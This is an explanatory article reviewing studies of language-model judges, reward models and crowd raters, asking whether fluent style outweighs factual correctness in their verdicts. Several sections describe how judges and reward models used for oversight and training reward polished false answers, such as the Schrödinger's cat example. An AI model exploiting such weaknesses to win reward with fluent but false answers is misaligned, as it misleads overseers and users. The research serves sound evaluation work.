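# Fluent style and factual correctness in the judgments of language models and crowd raters

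## What is a language model judge, and how are style and correctness told apart?

A language model judge is a language model (a text-generating system such as GPT-4 or Claude) prompted to score an answer or to pick the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. People used to do all of this evaluation and still do some of it, but human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of language model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts. Wu and Aji (2025) point out in *Style Over Substance* that agreement drops to roughly 60% when these are included.

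Both numbers measure agreement about which answer people preferred, not whether that answer was true. An answer's style is its grammar, spelling, tone and formatting, while its correctness depends on whether its claims are true and its reasoning is valid. Readers notice style quickly, but they need knowledge and time to check claims. Wu and Aji found that both human and model judges rated some answers with false statements above answers with bad grammar, and later experiments have tested how far that result holds.

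### What a judge receives and returns

For a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a text containing a question, two answers under neutral labels, and instructions. It returns the label of the better answer or declares a tie, often with a short explanation. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical set of instructions, in which the judge is asked to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Accuracy is given no priority over the other five criteria.

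A judge can also grade a single answer. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between this and comparing answers in pairs. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (12 systems make 66 pairs), so comparing every pair soon takes too many judgments. Grading answers one at a time takes fewer, but the grades may not show small differences between two good answers, and they may shift when the operator changes the judge model.

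Some judges also receive a reference answer, a trusted correct answer to compare with the one under review. Judging without one is called reference-free, and the judge then has only the text it is given and what it learned in training. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 both ways on ten maths questions, showing the answers in each order. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. Twenty trials on a 2023 model give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the misjudged problems when asked separately, and went wrong only after reading the answers it had to grade.

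*CompassVerifier* (2025) similarly distinguishes objective judgment, against a known answer, from subjective judgment of qualities such as usefulness or creativity. Many real questions don't fit neatly into either category, because the answer makes factual claims but nobody has written down the right ones. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A judge given only this careful, fluent reply found no error in three separate runs, but the same judge flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

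Crowd raters do the same task online for pay, without special training. Wu and Aji recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a question with two answers side by side, chose the better one or a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Researchers choose expert raters for their education or field knowledge, and Wu and Aji's experts had at least a master's degree. The distinction matters because researchers have often tested language model judges against crowd votes. If crowd raters don't check facts, a judge that also fails to check them can still match their votes closely.

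### Ranking, filtering and training

Developers use judges to rank models. They collect many pairwise verdicts and convert them into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each model has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected score of model A against model B, which is its probability of winning if one leaves ties aside:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1200 and B 900. The exponent is −300/400, or −0.75, and ten to that power is about 0.18. A's expected score, E_A, is therefore 1/1.18, or about 0.85, which means A should win about 85% of the time. Ratings of 1500 and 1200 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. With Wu and Aji's K of 32, A gains about 5 points for a win and loses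 about 27 for a loss. These changes are the same whether the judge chose the winning answer for its facts or for its grammar.

Judges also filter outputs. A system writes several candidate answers to one question, and a judge selects the one the user will see. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the common uses of judges, along with ranking and supplying the reward used to train models.

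In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that even with a reference answer, a weaker judge may mark overlong wrong answers as correct and so give the model misleading rewards.

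The reward can also come from a reward model, which a developer trains to give any answer a single score. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set out the usual recipe. The training data consist of a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, and training minimises the average of

−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, but on a different scale, with one unit of reward corresponding to about 174 Elo points. The data record which answer was chosen but not why. If the raters chose answers for their tone, a reward model can reproduce their choices by scoring tone.

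Liu and colleagues used an openly available reward model to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score to 4.66, so a system that kept the highest-scoring answer would have kept a false one. This single example is only weak evidence about reward models in general.

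### Oversight without a second check

Here, oversight means checking an AI system's work to correct, select or train it. Other writers define it differently. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes audits before deployment, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use "AI Oversight" to mean language models evaluating and supervising other language models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* concerns the harder case in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one.

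A judge's mistake does little harm when someone else will catch it. If a judge approves faulty code and the programmer then runs the tests, the programmer loses a few minutes. But if the answer concerns a drug interaction and the reader has no medical training, the judge's verdict may be the only check on it. Systematic errors are also worse than random ones. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while a consistent preference for polished writing adds up, raising some models' ratings or rewarding the habit of writing that way.

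Even researchers who distrust language model judges end up relying on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against treating a model's verdict as the truth, yet people labeled only 15 of the 54 directories in its own benchmark. A model tuned to match human scores labeled the other 39, because there would otherwise have been no benchmark. Statistically correcting a judge's errors helps, but according to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, it cannot cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

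### Changing one thing at a time

A judge can be tested on whether it picks the better of two answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, but these answers differ in style as well as content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well style alone predicts which answer is labeled better. Simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. In one of these, RewardBench, the designers had kept the right answer no longer than the wrong one so that judges could not benefit from preferring longer answers. This made shortness a cue to the right answer, which was the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs.

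A controlled experiment separates the effects of style and correctness by changing only the style, or only the facts, and observing how the judge's verdict changes. To change the facts, the experimenter inserts a deliberate mistake, called an injected error, at a known place in an otherwise sound answer. For example, the question might be why water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain.

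| | Polished | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The air pressure is lower up there, so water boils at a lower temperature. | Up there air pressure is more low, so water it boil at more low temperature. |
| **Wrong** | The air pressure is higher up there, so water boils at a lower temperature. | Up there air pressure is more high, so water it boil at more low temperature. |

The two polished answers differ only in their facts, so comparing them tests whether the judge detects the error. Comparing the two clumsy answers tests the same ability in bad English. The two correct answers differ only in style, as do the two wrong ones, so a consistent preference within either pair must come from style. Comparing the correct, polished answer with the wrong, clumsy one is a poor test, because a judge could pick the right answer from the grammar alone, without any knowledge of physics.

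The remaining comparison is between the clumsy correct answer and the polished wrong one. Correctness favours the first and style the second, so the verdict indicates which weighed more. A wrong verdict alone is ambiguous, since the judge may have missed the error, or detected it but given more weight to the grammar. The comparison between the two polished answers helps to separate these cases. If a judge picks the correct answer there but prefers the wrong one when the correct one is clumsy, it could evidently tell the two claims apart.

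Liu and colleagues built a larger grid on the same plan for reward models. Each correct and each wrong answer comes in three styles, which are concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type). Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine pairings per question. They call a pairing easy when the correct answer has the richer style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the wrong answer has the richer style.

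In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) vary both injected errors and presentation to test language model judges. GPT-4o wrote 2,092 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed, and each pair has a plain, a polished and a padded version. A judge passes the style test only if it picks the sound answer in both the plain and polished versions. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most conditions of the full set, so a weakness in the judges of 2023 may not apply to later ones. However, the general polishing procedure rewrites both answers in a pair. It therefore tests whether a change of style upsets a correct verdict, but not whether a judge would choose the flawed answer if only that answer were polished.

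Such designs need further controls. Judges favour answers based on their position, so careful experimenters present each pair in both orders. Experimenters also need to control for length, because a longer answer can look more thorough whatever its grammar. The wording alone can also reveal the injected error. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes a pair of answers about the doctrine of double effect, a principle in ethics, that differ in only one phrase. The correct answer says the action is permissible "apart from its effects", and the wrong one says "only because of its effects". Both end with the words "regardless of its consequences", so the wrong answer contradicts itself and a judge could reject it without knowing any ethics.

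Chen and colleagues evaluate judges with two measures. Invariance is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and sensitivity is the probability that it changes after an edit that should. Both are needed, because a judge that never changed its verdict would have perfect invariance, and one that always changed it would have perfect sensitivity. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim. The 31.9% figure does not apply directly to plain factual errors, which are less subtle than exaggeration. But the results show that a judge can resist distraction by wording and still miss a change in substance.

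### When a preference for style is an error

Good style is a legitimate merit because clear sentences save the reader time and a tidy list can make instructions easier to follow. Evaluators of machine translation have long scored fluency separately from adequacy, and both count toward a translation's quality. A judge can therefore reasonably pick the more polished of the two correct answers about boiling water.

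Tan and colleagues propose that an answer should first do what the user asked, then be correct, and that style should decide only between answers that do both. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question, and "Madrid" ranks above "Barcelona" however awkwardly it is phrased. This strict order is debatable in some cases. Wu and Aji observe that an email draft with a wrong detail may still be of some use, and that an accurate account of black holes is of little use to an eight-year-old who cannot follow it. But when readers depend on the facts and cannot check them, a judge that prefers a polished wrong answer to a clumsy correct one has made an error.

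Style can also affect how a judge assesses correctness. If a judge is asked only which of two answers is more accurate, and both make the same claims, a consistent preference for the better-looking one is a mistake, even though the judge has not picked a false answer over a true one. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes such a test, in which the judge sees the same correct answer twice, once plain and once with a Markdown bullet in front, and has to say which is more faithful to the facts. Because the test keeps the order fixed, a preference for one position could be mistaken for a preference for bullets.

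Whether a judge has made an error depends on what the operator asked it to assess. If the criterion is accuracy, a change of tone should not affect the verdict, but if the criterion is tone, it should. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit bias, which comes from the instructions, from implicit bias, which is the weighting a judge applies on its own even when the instructions list the criteria.

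Some edits that seem purely stylistic also change a sentence's meaning. Changing "the method may improve forecasts" to "the method improves forecasts" makes the sentence crisper but also turns a guarded claim into a firm one that the evidence may not support. An experimenter who polished answers by deleting such hedges would be changing their factual content and recording the result as an effect of style. Chen and colleagues therefore exclude changes to hedges from their style edits, and they use human annotators, with a minimum level of agreement, to decide whether an edit changes the correct verdict.

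## Do judges punish bad grammar more than false statements?

The evidence that they do starts with an experiment by Wu and Aji, in which GPT-4, Claude-1, crowd raters and expert raters judged the same kinds of answer. Only the two models clearly preferred answers with false statements to answers with bad grammar. The experiment appeared as a preprint in July 2023 and in conference proceedings in January 2025. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are for the language model judges of 2023.

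### Twelve kinds of answer

Wu and Aji started with a public set of 80 questions. They removed the mathematics, coding and estimation questions because these take effort to check, and the role-play and creative writing tasks because these depend on taste. They expected the public to easily understand the 40 general questions that remained, such as how best to deal with stress.

GPT-4 wrote all the answers, using a different prompt for each of six kinds. One kind was correct, and three contained deliberate factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major). The other two were meant to be factually correct but to read like an English learner's writing. The "advanced learner" prompt asked for two or three minor grammar and spelling mistakes, and the "intermediate learner" prompt for at least five major mistakes of grammar and fluency. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words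 and a short one of about 50, for twelve versions in all. GPT-4 sometimes left the errors out, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited the ones that did not fit their kind.

Their sample answers on stress show how much the kinds of answer differ. The one with major errors recommends "drinking 10 cups of coffee a day" and a practice called Floga, which combines yoga with playing the flute. The one with minor errors advises ten hours of sleep and recommends meditating under an invented professional named John Zen. The intermediate learner gives sound advice in broken English: "you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation, get with plenty sleep". The advanced learner begins, "Whenevr feeling stressed, always remember to take deep breathes."

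The study compared each of the 12 kinds of answer with every other kind on all 40 questions, in both orders. That made 66 pairs and 5,280 comparisons (66 × 2 × 40). The 377 crowd raters all lived in the United States and had good records on at least 5,000 earlier tasks. Each rater judged about 14 comparisons, which gave roughly one crowd verdict per comparison.

Expert raters cost more, and the 20 experts judged only 200 comparisons in total, after two tutorials on the criteria. All had degrees from English-speaking countries, but Wu and Aji did not choose them for expertise in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged the full set. Wu and Aji included Claude-1 as a check in case GPT-4 favoured text it had written itself.

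### What the ratings imply

Wu and Aji converted the verdicts of each group into Elo ratings. These are the ratings of the long answers:

| Kind of answer (about 100 words) | Crowd raters | Expert raters | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
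| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Advanced learner (light language errors) | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Intermediate learner (heavy language errors) | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The claim that judges punish bad grammar more than false statements rests on comparing answers that contain major factual errors with the intermediate learner's answers. GPT-4's verdicts give the factually wrong answers an Elo rating of 861 and the learner's answers 771. With that 90-point gap, the Elo formula predicts that the factually wrong answer should win about 63% of the time. Claude-1's verdicts give a 75-point gap, which corresponds to 61%.

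The crowd rated the false answers only 10 points above the ungrammatical ones, so a false answer should win 51% of the time, which amounts to indifference. But the experts rated the false answers 216 points below the ungrammatical ones, so a false answer should win only 22% of the time.

These percentages come from each kind's results against all eleven others, with a tie counted as half a win. They are estimates of how the two kinds would fare against each other, and the paper does not give the results of direct comparisons between them.

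The other rows show that GPT-4 did penalize factual errors. Compared with the correct answer, one minor factual error lowered the rating by 67 points, about three minor ones by 276, and about three major ones by 621. The advanced learner's mistakes lowered it by 269 points, about as much as three minor factual errors, and the intermediate learner's by 711. The experts' ratings fell by 270 points for major factual errors but by only 24 and 54 for the two levels of learner English. The crowd raters penalized no kind of error heavily, with 76 points between their highest-rated and lowest-rated kinds of long answer.

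The two learners' answers differ at least as much in the number and severity of their mistakes as in the type, so the gap between them does not show that judges forgive bad spelling and punish bad grammar. Wu and Aji label the advanced learner's errors as spelling and the intermediate learner's as grammatical, but the advanced learner's prompt asked for both types, and the sample answer contains "A balance diet" as well as "Whenevr".

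The short answers provide a partial replication. This table gives the implied chance that an answer with major factual errors beats an intermediate learner's answer of the same length:

| Judge | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | 68% |
| Claude-1 | 61% | 67% |
| Crowd raters | 51% | 52% |
| Expert raters | 22% | 47% |

When the answers are shorter, the results for the models and the crowd barely change, but the experts' clear preference for the true answer almost disappears. This may be partly because the prompts for short answers required the same number of mistakes in half the space, which makes the broken English denser and harder to follow.

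The expert results also rest on few verdicts. Each kind of answer appeared in about 33 of the 200 expert comparisons, against 880 in the full set. With 33 evenly matched comparisons, chance typically shifts a win rate by about nine percentage points, equivalent to about 60 Elo points. Chance would not easily explain a gap of 216 points, but the 23-point gap for short answers could easily be noise.

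Wu and Aji also conclude that people are less decisive than models, citing the narrow spread of the human ratings. The small sample may partly explain the experts' narrow spread, because all ratings start at the same value and have less room to move apart over 33 comparisons than over 880. It cannot explain the crowd's, because the crowd judged the full set. Ties are more direct evidence of indecision. The experts declared a tie in 20% of comparisons and the crowd in 9%, against 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude-1.

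### How far the judges agreed

The ratings are averages, and judges can produce similar averages while disagreeing about individual pairs. Wu and Aji measured agreement on individual comparisons with Cohen's kappa. If p_o is the share of comparisons on which two judges agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each picks the first answer, the second or a tie, then

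κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a kappa of 0.51. Given how often each used the three verdicts, that corresponds to agreeing on about 74% of comparisons, where chance would give 46%. Kappa was far lower for every pair that included human raters. It was 0.08 between crowd and expert raters, which corresponds to about 43% agreement, where chance would give 38%. The crowd's kappa was 0.11 with GPT-4 and 0.10 with Claude-1, and the experts' was 0.09 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude-1.

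The study's design caused some of this disagreement. Many of the 66 pairings compared two nearly equal answers, such as a correct one and one with a single wrong number, and a rater who misses the wrong number has little basis for choosing. Still, the low figures mean that the experts' ratings should be read as an average of often conflicting verdicts, not as a consensus among 20 people. Because the two models agreed with each other much more than with any human group, Claude-1's result is only partly independent support for GPT-4's.

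### Unequal doses

Even if the ratings are right about GPT-4 and Claude-1, they don't show that these models punished bad grammar more than false statements in general, because the ungrammatical answers had more errors. The false answers had about three major errors, while the ungrammatical ones had at least five. In the sample ungrammatical answer, nearly every phrase contains a mistake.

GPT-4 penalized factual errors less than language errors in total, but more per error. Three major factual errors lowered the score by 621 Elo points, or about 207 each, while at least five major language errors lowered it by 711, or at most 142 each. Elo points need not add up evenly, so these averages don't reliably measure the effect of a single error. They do show that the overall result depends on how many errors of each kind the experimenters chose to inject. The gap would probably have been wider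 with one major factual error and ten language errors, and might well have reversed with six factual errors and two language errors.

No experiment can exactly equate amounts of bad grammar and falsehood, since a misplaced verb and a false claim have no common unit. A better design would vary both and find where a judge penalizes them equally. Wu and Aji's table allows a rough version of this. GPT-4 rated answers with an advanced learner's two or three small language mistakes (1213) nearly the same as answers with about three minor factual errors (1206). The experts rated the advanced learner's answers (1138) nearly the same as answers with one minor factual error (1137). By this crude comparison, GPT-4 penalized the language mistakes more heavily, relative to factual errors, than the experts did.

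Bad grammar can also make an answer's content unclear. Wu and Aji print one of the short advanced learner answers, on resolving conflict at work, which includes the sentence "One can also differing emotions to minimize encounters." They count the answer as factually correct, but that sentence has no clear meaning. A judge that marks the answer down may be responding to missing information. This matters more for the intermediate learner's answers, where the mistakes are worse, and it makes part of the 711-point penalty reasonable.

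Some of the factual errors aren't clear-cut either. The minor-error answer on stress suggests running a marathon, which is odd advice for a stressed person but isn't false in the way a wrong date is.

However, Wu and Aji asked the two models to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and did not mention grammar. Feuer and colleagues would call a grammar penalty under such a prompt an implicit bias. Helpfulness might cover readability, since an answer that is hard to read is less helpful. But accuracy was also on the list, and a judge that gave it much weight should not have ranked advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day above sound advice in poor English. GPT-4 could apparently tell which answers were more accurate, since it ranked the ungrammatical ones well above those with major factual errors when Wu and Aji asked it about accuracy alone.

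Given a prompt that combined several criteria, two models from 2023 moderately preferred fluent answers with about three serious errors to correct answers in badly broken English. This supports a narrower claim than the one usually drawn from the experiment. The size of the preference was estimated from 40 questions, without confidence intervals.

### Grammar and spelling with the content held fixed

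Later researchers asked the simpler question of how much a judge deducts for bad grammar or spelling when the content stays the same. Most of this work comes from education, where language models grade students' answers one at a time.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer: one with errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two open models from 2024, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, grade all the answers from 1 to 10. In the prompt, they instructed the models to judge only content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation or style.

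In the essays, both models deducted points anyway. They deducted the least for grammatical errors, 0.60 points with LLaMA and 0.30 with Qwen. The deductions were 1.35 and 0.90 points for non-native phrasing, and 1.90 and 1.20 for informal language. In mathematics and programming, grammatical errors made no statistically significant difference to either model's scores. Across the twelve conditions in those two subjects, the only significant penalty was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

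Each of these averages rests on 20 pairs of answers, and Jadhav and colleagues ran 18 significance tests. Qwen's grammar penalty, with a p-value of 0.010, would not remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests, while LLaMA's, below 0.001, might. The tests found no significant penalty in mathematics, but a small one might not have shown up in the scores, because the models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks and could award only whole points. The result does rule out a large penalty, and both models still recognised correct solutions when the English around them was poor.

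The difference in scales partly explains how a deduction of half a point in a grade can be consistent with GPT-4's 711-point Elo drop for the intermediate learner. An Elo gap reflects how consistently a judge prefers one answer, so a judge that always slightly prefers the grammatical answer will produce a very large gap. A deduction of 0.3 points in a grade could therefore decide nearly every comparison between two answers of equal content. It would seldom lead the judge to prefer a false answer, provided the judge deducts more than that for the falsehood. Jadhav and colleagues couldn't test whether it does, because all their answers were correct.

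Their grammar condition also mixes several kinds of mistake, so it is unclear whether the graders reacted to verbs, spelling or commas. *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of essay scoring in 25 language models, shows how to separate them. A language model rewrites each essay with instructions to make it worse in one respect and keep everything else constant. The sentence "Three tours will be given" becomes "Three tour will be give" in the grammar version and "Three tuors will be given" in the spelling version. The separation is still imperfect, because the spelling version of the sample essay also loses the capital letters at the start of sentences, which a scoring model could partly treat as bad grammar.

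The clearest null result concerns spelling. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) studied an automated system that scores a test of personal and professional skills such as teamwork. Students read about a difficult situation and write a few sentences on how they would handle it. GPT-5-family language models check each response for relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to settle a disagreement, and a separate statistical formula turns those findings into a score from 1 to 5.

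Walsh and Ivan corrupted 545 real responses by replacing, deleting or inserting random characters. The average score was 3.11 for the original responses, 3.21 with 10% of the characters altered and 2.98 with 30% altered. At 30% the text is barely legible. In their demonstration, "spelling errors" becomes "speloiVg errgprs". Scores started to fall noticeably at 35%. At 50%, where little readable text remains, the average was 1.70.

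The same study roughly compared the effects of bad spelling and bad content. When Walsh and Ivan paired each response with a question about a different skill, so that it was off-topic, the average score fell to 1.69. Altering half of all characters lowered the average about as much, and altering 30% lowered it less than a tenth as much. Content clearly affected this system's scores more than spelling did, although the test used off-topic answers rather than false ones. Using simpler vocabulary and shorter sentences to bring the responses from a tenth-grade reading level to below a fifth-grade one lowered the average only from 3.11 to 3.00.

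This result warrants caution. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. They built the system to reward content and fitted its formula to more than 26,000 responses scored by trained people. A model that receives only two answers and a list of criteria has no such formula to keep it focused on content. Random typing errors also differ from the broken sentence structure of Wu and Aji's intermediate learner. Walsh and Ivan warn that systems built on weaker models may handle misspelled text less well. Even so, language models can evidently assess writing without penalizing bad spelling.

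*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for students' answers graded against a list of criteria. Typing errors and errors like those made by scanning software measurably lowered the model's grading accuracy, while paraphrasing had almost no effect. Automatically replacing words with synonyms, which leaves the spelling intact, lowered accuracy the most. In the rejected answers that the researchers examined, the new word had changed the meaning or no longer fitted the grammar. A lower score may therefore be partly a correct response to lost meaning, both here and for the badly worded learner answers in Wu and Aji's study.

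### Learners' essays and human grades

Studies of real essays compare the grades that language models and people give. They are more realistic than experiments with altered text, but they can't isolate the effect of grammar, because essays with more grammatical mistakes usually differ in other ways too.

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, grade more than 5,000 student essays from three collections. Compared with human graders, the models gave lower scores to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling mistakes, and higher scores to short or underdeveloped essays. This could equally mean that models penalize surface errors too heavily or that human graders reward length and overlook small mistakes. Deducting points for grammar is also not necessarily a fault here, since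 two of the three collections explicitly include language or writing conventions in their grading criteria.

Models may also grade more severely than people in general. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compared ChatGPT and Llama with human graders on one of the same collections, and both models scored the essays lower than people did. If a model marks down most essays, its low scores for those with spelling mistakes may have little to do with spelling.

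Recent models also grade more harshly than human raters do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave 258 essays by learners of English to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheaper models in their makers' current ranges. Two trained raters had already scored each essay on six criteria. When their scores were averaged, 36.3% fell in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for any of the models. The models matched the average human score exactly in 14% to 30% of cases, while the two raters matched each other in 51%. Some of the gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up.

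Learner English cannot be the whole cause, because the same three models also gave lower scores than the human raters did on most of the other material that the study rated on graded scales, including chatbot conversations and written answers to questions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that human raters follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. For example, the top level of the grammar scale calls for native-like writing, and a judge that takes this literally may withhold the top score over a slip that a trained rater would forgive. To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest grading the essays again with sample essays for each level and a grammar scale that names observable features rather than native-like writing, but nobody has yet done so.

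## Do human raters catch errors in well-written answers?

Crowd raters miss many factual errors in fluent answers, and they miss more when the answer sounds confident. Wu and Aji found that crowd raters had almost no preference between answers with serious falsehoods and answers in broken English, but the errors in those answers were injected. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines errors that language models make on their own, in text with very few grammar mistakes.

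### Which errors lower a score

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 answers to prompts that asked for a summary of a news article, a description of a product or an explanation of how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the original collections. One group of crowd raters checked each answer for ten faults, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, bad grammar, factual error and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request). A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important.

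To estimate how much each fault lowered the score, Hosking and colleagues used lasso regression. If e_j is 1 when fault j is present and 0 otherwise, the predicted score is

w_0 − Σ w_j e_j,

and the method chooses the weights w_j that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, α Σ |w_j|, here with α = 0.01. The penalty sets weak weights to exactly zero. Refusal got the largest weight. Factual error and inconsistency got much smaller ones, and four of the ten faults got none.

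Bad grammar was one of those four, but this doesn't mean that raters tolerate it. In the usual software version of the method, the penalty lowers a weight by about α/(p(1−p)), where p is the share of answers with that fault. For a fault in 1% of answers, this is about one point on the five-point scale. Grammar mistakes were about that rare, so they would have had to lower ratings by more than a point to get any weight. Raters marked factual errors in about 6% of answers, so the penalty lowered their weight by less than 0.2 points. Refusals were rarer, at about 2%, and still ranked first. The penalty therefore does not explain the low weight of factual errors, but the experiment cannot show whether factual errors or bad grammar lowered ratings more.

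The raters who gave the scores may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and thought them minor. The other group may also have marked the wrong answers as containing errors. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed raters an answer written for a different request. The raters correctly scored it below the answer to the actual request more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such answers as factually wrong more often, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and then find faults to match it.

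### Confident wording

A second experiment compared the crowd's error marks with a more careful count. Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 new answers, some under hidden instructions to sound either unsure or authoritative. Crowd raters marked the errors, and the three researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. This table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

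| Tone of the answer | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. They also knew what they were testing and were not outside experts. Still, chance doesn't easily explain the gap between their count and the crowd's, except for the unsure answers.

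Individual raters may have caught somewhat more errors than the table suggests. Hosking and colleagues combined about four raters' marks by majority in the first experiment, and apparently in this one, counting a tie as half an error. If each rater independently spotted 30% of the errors, the combined marks would include only about 22% of them. At the default tone, the crowd marked errors at about 21% of the researchers' rate.

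In a later experiment, reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues added factual errors, fake references or richer formatting to answers and counted how often the change swayed human and model judges. Both were swayed, to varying degrees.

### The cost of checking

Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters look for shortcuts. Raters notice fluency as they read, but to check a fact they have to search for it and compare what they find with the answer. A rater paid a fixed fee per task earns less per hour by doing this. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds that people have long used tone, fluency and length as signs of expertise, so a rater who skips the search may still feel that they have judged the content.

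Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study spent little time checking answers. Those who marked errors earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. That included reading the request and both answers, answering all the questions about them, and any fact-checking on Wikipedia or Google, which the instructions asked for. Raters who only gave scores were not asked to check anything. They earned £0.30 a pair and spent less than a minute and a half on each.

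If raters miss errors mainly because checking takes effort, they should catch errors that are easy to check. Studies of citations partly support this. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked down research answers whose citations did not match their own reference lists, which a reader can see without leaving the page. Checking whether a cited web page supports a claim takes longer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined this on a public website where users compare two answers from models that can search the web. A language model classified the citations in about 800 conversations, and the study estimated how each type affected the odds of winning a vote. The coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. For either type, a difference of one unit on the study's scale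 would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%.

These are correlations, and people may have preferred the answers with more irrelevant citations for other reasons. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones, so some readers evidently do notice when a citation is unrelated to the answer.

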